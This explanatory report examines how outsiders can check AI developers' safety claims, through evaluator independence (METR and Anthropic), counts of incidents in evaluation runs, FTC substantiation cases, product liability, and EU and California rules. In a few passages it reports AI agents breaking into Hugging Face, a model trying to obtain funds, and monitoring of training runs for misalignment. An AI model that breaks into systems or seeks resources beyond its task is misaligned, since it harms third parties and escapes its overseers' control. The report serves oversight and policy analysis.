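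The company being evaluated also influences the measurements. Anthropic devised the version of the index that METR used, ran the internal benchmarks, and decided which data to collect. Even a company acting in good faith naturally collects the data that help it build models, and those may not be the data that would reveal a danger. After the February report, METR recommended that Anthropic improve its surveys and report evidence that gives earlier warning, partly to change what the company measures.

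Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom banking regulators place inside banks, but those examiners have legal authority. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

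Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its two reviews of the August report. Since then, METR has contradicted the impression Anthropic gave about its own early-warning threshold and announced that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence. An independent reviewer is more likely than a captured one to do either, so readers should trust METR's judgment more. The point about authority still stands, because METR can tell the public that a safety case is weak but can't make Anthropic delay a model.

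The value of an evaluation depends partly on whether anyone acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluators published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, and the researchers classified 211 of them as potentially serious safety hazards traceable to particular models or developers.

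| Outcome | Findings |
|---|---|
| Met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, had a specific, proportionate and publicly documented response from the company | 25 |
| Of these, had no such response | 154 (86%) |

The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because the study counted a change as a response only if it was public and explicitly linked to the finding. A company that quietly repaired a flaw would be counted as having ignored it. But a developer that wants credit for listening could easily publish the connection. Governments did not make up for the lack of company action. The study found some policy response to 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case led to binding action.

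The best argument for the current arrangements is that no law required companies to offer them, and they produce information that outsiders would not otherwise have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing METR's study and would accept the redactions if the study could not have happened without them. That seems right for a first attempt, but the argument is weaker once a company cites outside review as a reason to trust its safety case, because readers then need to know how much the reviewers could see.

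### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

The security incidents of July 2026 illustrate the problem of verification. Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's agents, presumably had its own records. But when incidents leave traces only in the developer's systems, everyone else has to rely on the developer's count of them.

Anthropic searched 141,006 of its evaluation runs and reported three incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the company had not fully answered earlier questions. The office asked what period, models and kinds of test the runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. It also asked how one model had tried to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding.

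Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000, but the figure means little without knowing what share of incidents the search detects. An outside team could estimate how many were missed by searching the same runs independently. Suppose Anthropic finds three incidents and the outside team finds four, including two of Anthropic's three. This suggests that the outside team catches about two thirds of all incidents, so its four would imply a total of about six.

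Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate of incidents would probably be too low, because both teams are likely to miss the same well-hidden ones, and very rough, because the numbers are so small. It would still be better than a single count from the company whose models caused the incidents. Making it would require access to every run, which narrowly scoped pilots do not give.

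The same gap affects safety cases. When Anthropic published its August report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5. Claim 2 covers misalignment that Anthropic knows of, so its scope depends partly on what Anthropic has read.

### What a report has to disclose

Readers who cannot see the evidence can still judge a review if it tells them enough about how the reviewers worked. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for the conditions that evaluators work under, called AEF-1, and Transluce has promised to document its pilot accordingly. Together with what evaluators already do, it suggests a reasonable minimum:

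| What to disclose | Why a reader needs it | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim, and the models and dates it covers | Newer or unreleased models may fall outside it | Anthropic dates its report's coverage to July 15 |
| Access requested, granted and refused | A clean result may come from a narrow search | Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's answers |
| The company's power to veto, edit, redact or delay, and whether it used it | The text may omit the worst findings | METR opens its reviews with a statement on redactions |
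| Whether redacted evidence affected the conclusions | The public evidence may point elsewhere | METR lists important evidence that it could not discuss |
| Payment, free resources and personal ties | These may influence judgment | METR discloses its social ties to AI companies |
| Which data the evaluator produced itself | The company may have chosen or miscounted the rest | METR described its sources for Mythos 5.1 |
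| What the company changed in response | A finding helps only if someone acts on it | Rare, on the Belfer Center's evidence |

The third row matters because vetoes can mislead the public even when every published review is accurate. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, five of them unfavorable, and companies veto four of the unfavorable ones. The public then sees six reviews, five of them favorable. Requiring evaluators to announce each veto would correct most of this distortion, even if the vetoed reviews stayed secret.

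A statement about redactions is informative even when nothing important was redacted. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators state that no redacted information was important to their conclusions except where noted. Readers can treat most of that report as complete, but they have to read the November assessment as a summary by people who saw better evidence than they could show.

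In cases like that, a second set of evaluators could read the same confidential evidence and reach a conclusion before seeing the first team's. If METR and the second group both arrived at about 2, readers would have more reason to accept the figure without seeing the data. If the second group arrived at 1.3, readers would learn that the hidden evidence is as ambiguous as METR warned. Anthropic could arrange this without revealing anything more to its competitors, provided that the second group protects the evidence as well as METR does.

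## What does the law require of claims about AI products?

An outside evaluator can tell the public that a company's evidence is weak, but a court or consumer protection agency can order the company to produce evidence, change what it tells customers or pay for harm. Most of the rules they apply are much older than language models, and lawmakers and judges developed them for ordinary goods such as pills and cars.

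These rules often concern whether a product works. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that this question comes before most ethical ones and that scholars and lawmakers tend to skip it. Audits of hiring software, for example, mainly check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, and rarely check whether it can identify good employees. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

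Raji and colleagues started from a database of over 800 incidents and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No available data could support the prediction | Software that infers criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering failures | Developers choose a bad design, carry it out badly or leave out safety features | Idaho built a formula for disability assistance after discarding two thirds of its records because of errors |
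| Failures after deployment | Real conditions, attackers or unplanned uses defeat the system | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photos in almost half of a year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failures | Sellers overstate or misdescribe what the product does | The startup ScaleFactor advertised AI bookkeeping, but accountants did most of it by hand |

Raji and colleagues selected cases in which the technology had failed, so their collection shows how AI products fail but not how often. Part of their argument is also out of date. In 2022, they called fears of losing control of a highly intelligent system "extremely premature", since a system has to work before it can work too well. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked well enough to break into another company. But the central point still holds for individual products, because a company can build a bad tax adviser on an excellent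 model.

Raji and colleagues add that legal cases get easier when a product doesn't work. A regulator may struggle to show that an algorithm is unfair, but can compare what the seller promised with what the product did.

### Evidence before advertising

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without showing that the seller meant to deceive anyone or that anyone believed the claim. Since its 1972 Pfizer decision, it has required advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it, a duty called substantiation. The FTC (1984) explained in a policy statement that an objective claim implies the seller has grounds for it, and that customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none.

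A company can therefore break the law with a claim that turns out to be true. If a developer advertises a guess that its chatbot answers 95% of tax questions correctly, and later tests confirm the figure, the developer still lacked a reasonable basis when it ran the advertisement.

When an advertisement refers to evidence, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least the evidence it mentions. When an advertisement doesn't refer to evidence, the FTC weighs six factors to decide how much the company needs. The right-hand column shows how these factors might apply to an AI tax adviser.

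| Factor | Possible application |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | A stated error rate implies that someone measured it |
| Product | Most buyers can't judge tax advice for themselves |
| Consequences if the claim is false | Customers pay penalties or too much tax |
| Benefits if the claim is true | People who can't afford an accountant learn of a cheaper option |
| Cost of getting evidence | Accountants can check a few hundred returns fairly cheaply |
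| What experts consider reasonable | Probably a test on realistic returns, rather than an exam |

Advertisers are also responsible for what their ads reasonably imply. A video of an AI agent booking a flight shows only that the agent did it once, but many viewers will conclude that it usually succeeds. The company should therefore know the agent's success rate before showing the video.

The FTC can consider later evidence when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, whether gaps in the earlier evidence mattered and how broad an order should be. But a company cannot use new tests to replace evidence it should have had from the start. This restriction applies only when the FTC charges a lack of substantiation. If it charges that a claim is false, evidence from any date can count.

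The legal standard is stricter than ordinary practice in AI research, where people often publish a surprising result and let others find out whether it holds. That is reasonable for research, but customers may have already spent their money by the time someone tries to repeat the test.

### The detector that was 98% accurate

Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its customers mostly submitted marketing copy, but the FTC alleged that the model behind the tool had been tuned only for academic writing. On non-academic text written by AI, the tool was right about 53% of the time. CyberScoop reported that, according to the complaint, Workado had not built or trained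 the model. A company that sells a product built on someone else's model still needs evidence for its own claims.

The likelihood ratio shows how much the difference in accuracy matters to a customer. A detector that is 98% accurate on both human and AI texts flags AI texts at 49 times the rate of human texts (0.98 ÷ 0.02). At 53% accuracy on both, it flags them at only 1.13 times the rate. The table assumes that AI wrote half of the submitted texts.

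| Detector | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Chance that AI wrote a flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| As advertised | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| 53% accurate on both kinds | 53% | 47% | 53% |
| 53% accurate on AI texts, with few false alarms (invented) | 53% | 5% | 91% |

The FTC described the 53% figure in the third row in two ways. Its press release gives it as the accuracy on general-purpose content, and an FTC official said that the product ["did no better than a coin toss"](#). The analysis gives it as the accuracy on AI-generated text only.

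If the detector rarely flagged human writing, it would have been much better than a coin toss, but the advertised 98% figure would still have been false or unsupported.

A company has a poor excuse for lacking evidence that is inexpensive to gather, and a proper test would have cost Workado very little. Even 100 samples of non-academic text would have given a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, more than enough to tell 53% from 98%.

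Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The order became final on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The FTC explains that Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them, and that it must keep that evidence. The evidence must also be timely, which matters for AI because a detector tested on last year's models may miss text from this year's.

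The weakness of this system is that it mostly governs future conduct. Raji and colleagues note that the FTC formally has no power to fine a company for a first violation of its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Instead, it usually obtains an order, and the company faces penalties if it breaks that order. For Workado, these could reach $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC. A seller who expects at worst an order may decide to advertise a product before testing the claims.

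DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC's final order required it to pay $193,000. The FTC alleged that the company had neither tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed at the level of a human lawyer nor hired attorneys to check the quality of its work. A high score on the bar exam would probably not have been enough to support the claim, which was about drafting documents and giving advice.

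Neither case settles what evidence a developer needs for a broader claim, such as that a model is safe for children. The law firm Crowell & Moring says in a 2025 note to clients, *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing. The firm expects them to require information about both testing and training.

### The investigation and lawsuits of 2026

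The FTC has been investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, since the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In mid-October it sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the agency asked for marketing materials and for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Investigators can use these to compare what a company told its customers with what it knew.

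On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that a spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design. It also said it expected disproportionate government scrutiny.

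A demand for documents is not a finding that anyone broke the law. In 1984 the FTC expected to rarely make substantiation investigations public before they ended, but it confirmed this wider investigation early on. The publicity can hurt a company before anyone has shown wrongdoing, and Anthropic was about to sell shares. But customers who rely on these companies' safety claims have an interest in knowing that a regulator doubts those claims.

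States can enforce their own consumer protection laws without waiting for the FTC. On October 14, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

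OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot". In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published in October, the company said it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Better monitoring today doesn't show whether the safeguards in July were reasonable. To decide that, a court would need to know what OpenAI's staff had seen in earlier tests and what precautions other developers were taking at the time.

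A third suit goes much further, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed it in San Francisco on November 12 against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to the Claims Journal. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. Raji and colleagues had pointed to the state's Unfair Competition Law in 2022 because it lets private parties ask a court to stop conduct that violates other laws, even when they could not otherwise sue under those laws.

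The nonprofits cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. These warnings are good evidence that the leaders knew of a risk, but weaker evidence of how large it is. The leaders themselves have drawn a different conclusion, and their plans assume that development will continue. On November 30, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that developers could pass once they had adequate safeguards, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model.

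### When a product injures someone

Unlike substantiation rules, which govern what a seller says, product liability law covers harm, and an injured person can sue even if the seller advertised nothing. American law recognizes three kinds of defect, which *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) explains with ordinary goods. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, such as a soda bottle with a hairline crack. A design defect is a fault in the blueprint itself. A failure to warn leaves users unaware of a risk that isn't obvious.

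Courts have used several tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. Most courts now use some form of risk-utility test, which weighs the design's benefits against its risks. A stricter version, which few courts have adopted, requires the injured person to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have kept the benefits and reduced the risk.

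A hypothetical chatbot injures one user in 20,000 each year, at an average cost of $50,000 per injury, or $2.50 per user. If a filter would prevent all these injuries for $1 per user, a jury could reasonably find the design defective without it. But if the filter also blocks harmless answers worth $2 to the average user, its total cost is $3 and the original design looks acceptable. A court therefore needs to know how often the filter blocks harmless answers as well as how often it prevents harm.

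The duty to warn continues after the sale if a manufacturer learns, or should have learned, of a substantial risk. Sharkey concludes that developers cannot rely on tests done before release and ignore what happens when people use the model. The developer of a model may also be liable when another company builds the model into a product. In one case that Sharkey discusses, the Supreme Court held that a turbine's maker could have a duty to warn about asbestos in parts that others added later. By analogy, the developer of an image generator may have to act once it learns that customers are training the model further to produce abusive pictures.

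It is less clear whether software is a product. Courts have traditionally applied these rules to physical goods and excluded services, and Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. Many software failures also cause only financial loss, which courts usually leave to contract law. Sharkey proposes that courts instead ask whether something exposes society to grave and widespread harm, as AI can. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling did not decide whether the company was liable, and it does not bind other courts.

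Raji and colleagues cite the legal scholar Choi, who argues that no amount of testing can guarantee that complex software is free of bugs, so courts can't easily decide how much testing is reasonable. Choi suggests treating software like cars, for which courts accept that crashes will happen and ask how much the design added to the injuries. Raji and colleagues reply that many AI failures are more basic, and that courts can sometimes infer a defect simply because a product failed to do what it was obviously meant to do.

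A buyer who suffers no injury may still have a claim under warranty law. Goods come with an implied promise that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows that a buyer has a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgment, the goods must be fit for that purpose too. Compensation is roughly limited to the value of the sale, so a claim is more useful to a hospital with a large contract than to someone with a $20 subscription.

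### The European answer to hidden evidence

An injured person usually can't see how a model was trained or tested. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) addresses this problem. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

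A person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

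The court also presumes a defect, or its causal link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

Suppose a health app built on a language model recommends a dangerous dose and a patient is injured. The patient asks for the app's test results and records of the conversation, and the company refuses. Under the directive, the company then has to prove that the app was not defective. A company that hides evidence could now lose its case in a European court, whereas in a voluntary outside review it would lose some credibility at most.

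The directive compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial losses. A family that pays too much tax because of a chatbot's bad advice would have to rely on other law. The directive's preamble states that information is not a product, so courts may have to decide whether a wrong answer is a fault in the software or just false information. A company can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defense.

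### Rules written for AI

AI-specific laws can require evidence before anyone is hurt. Three of them, two voluntary and one binding, cover how developers test their models and report the results.

| | Evidence | Public statements | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) | Rigorous evaluations of severe risks, with serious elicitation and usually independent outside evaluators | Summaries of the developer's framework and model reports, where needed | Voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act |
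| California's SB 53 (2025) | Assessments of catastrophic risk under the developer's own framework | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Binding, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations (2026) | A clear objective, a suitable benchmark and an estimate of uncertainty | Test details and suitably qualified claims | Voluntary |

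The strictest parts of the European code apply only to models that pose systemic risks, a group that the AI Act defines partly by training compute. Developers that sign the code send a full report on each such model to the EU's AI Office, so officials see more than the public does. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the act and show their compliance in some other way.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has the most direct rule about public statements. It forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

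SB 53's ban on misleading statements will be hard to apply to claims that are accurate but incomplete, such as Anthropic's public statement about how far AI had sped up its research. The legality of such a statement would depend on whether it concerned catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, and whether the company had acted reasonably.

SB 53 also leaves the quality of the evidence largely to the developer. A company that accurately describes a weak assessment may comply with the law. NIST's draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers some of what is missing, including how to choose a benchmark and report uncertainty. But it is nonbinding guidance and applies only to automated benchmarks, which are a poor basis for claims about rare harms or determined attackers.

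### Proof in stages

Most of these rules treat a product's release as a single event, but a regulator can also loosen restrictions on a company as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The pilot began on October 5, and the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

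| Patients | Physician's role | Upper bound on the error rate after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| Later patients | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The bounds come from the rule of three and assume that the physician notices every error. In the first stage, the physician can stop a bad prescription before it does harm. Later, a patient may already be using the wrong cream when the physician finds the mistake, but by then a clean record would have shown that frequent mistakes are unlikely.

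The weekly sample can reveal a later change, such as after a model update. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate jumps to 5%, there is a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week and an 87% chance within two. If the rate rises only to 1%, it takes about ten weeks to reach an 87% chance. That delay is probably acceptable for acne creams but far too long for a drug that can kill.

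Even perfect agreement between the AI and a physician wouldn't show that patients get better. The physician may also tend to approve whatever the AI suggests. Utah could address both problems by having some physicians choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice, and by comparing how the patients' skin looks some weeks later.

### Does existing law already support continuing evaluation?

In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that American public law already provides much of what AI evaluation needs. They begin with a law school that nearly bought an AI platform under a contract forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school got the clause removed at the last minute. A federal agency could hardly have accepted such a clause for a high-stakes system, because government guidance requires agencies to keep the ability to test what they buy.

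Three bodies of law support this argument. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals and measure their results. The Evidence Act of 2018 requires them to list important questions about their programs and plan studies to answer those questions. Procurement rules let agencies demand prototypes and tests, and require contractors to keep evidence that their goods meet the agreed standard. This duty to keep evidence closely resembles substantiation, except that the buyer can set the standard in the contract.

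Ho and colleagues propose that agencies put more effort into evaluating AI when the stakes are higher. Agencies would track performance for every AI project, require continuous quality checks from vendors, and reserve randomized trials for the most important uses. They point out that benchmarks, red-teaming, impact assessments and audits cannot measure what difference a system makes, because none of them has a control group.

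Officials in Colorado tested a generative AI tool that helped staff gather facts for unemployment benefit claims. The staff liked it, and the results looked better than past performance, but the trial did not find the time savings the researchers had expected. The tool may have made different reviewers' work more consistent, which the state might value just as much. An agency that relied on user satisfaction would have missed both the lack of measured time savings and the possible gain in consistency.

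The most obvious objection to requiring trials is their cost. *In Defense of the Pfizer Factors* (Beales, Muris and Pitofsky, 2012) points out that a regulator can make two kinds of mistake, allowing false claims and blocking true ones. As an invented example, suppose 100 companies make similar claims, 30 of them false, and each false claim costs customers $200,000. A required trial that costs each company $40,000 and exposes every false claim would cost $4 million in total and save customers $6 million. If only ten of the claims were false, the trials would still cost $4 million but save only $2 million. This is a good argument for the FTC's flexible standard and against requiring a randomized trial for every chatbot.

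A related worry is that people who could benefit from a good product have to wait for it. Ho and colleagues reply that evaluation can speed up the spread of useful tools, because buyers hesitate less when they can see what works. This seems plausible for hospitals and government agencies, which buy slowly anyway. It is less convincing for a small company that can't afford a trial, or when a model will be out of date before the trial ends. Staged release reduces the problem because people can use the product while the evidence comes in.

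This scheme, like safety testing generally, is harder to apply to products without a fixed use. The law partly avoids this difficulty by focusing on the seller's claims and the product's foreseeable uses. A developer that calls its model a general assistant promises little, but if it advertises the model to accountants, it needs evidence of how the model performs on accounting tasks. For agents that act on their own, Ho and colleagues recommend testing the whole workflow against agreed limits on accuracy, safety and recovery from errors, and monitoring it continuously. This works for a buyer who knows the workflow, but much less well for the original developer.

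The most serious objection is that agencies may treat evaluation as a formality, and Ho and colleagues themselves supply much of the evidence for it. The Department of Homeland Security reported that its system for identifying dangerous travelers and cargo exceeded its target on every performance measure, but none of those measures covered accuracy or false alarms. In 2024, the department listed 26 AI applications that affect people's rights, but its 2025 evaluation plan mentions none of them. The Treasury has over 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time evaluators. A General Services Administration office that completed more than 120 evaluations for other agencies no longer exists.

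Ho and colleagues are therefore right that agencies have the legal authority, but it has produced little evaluation of AI so far. They respond that results depend on details such as measuring errors, giving outsiders access to data and penalizing vendors who refuse tests. Much of this costs money that Congress has not provided, and the most specific AI requirements rest on executive guidance that the next president can withdraw. Their cheapest proposal is to make contract terms that forbid testing unenforceable when a government system affects people's rights or safety. Without funding any evaluations itself, this would stop vendors from forbidding those that others are willing to fund.
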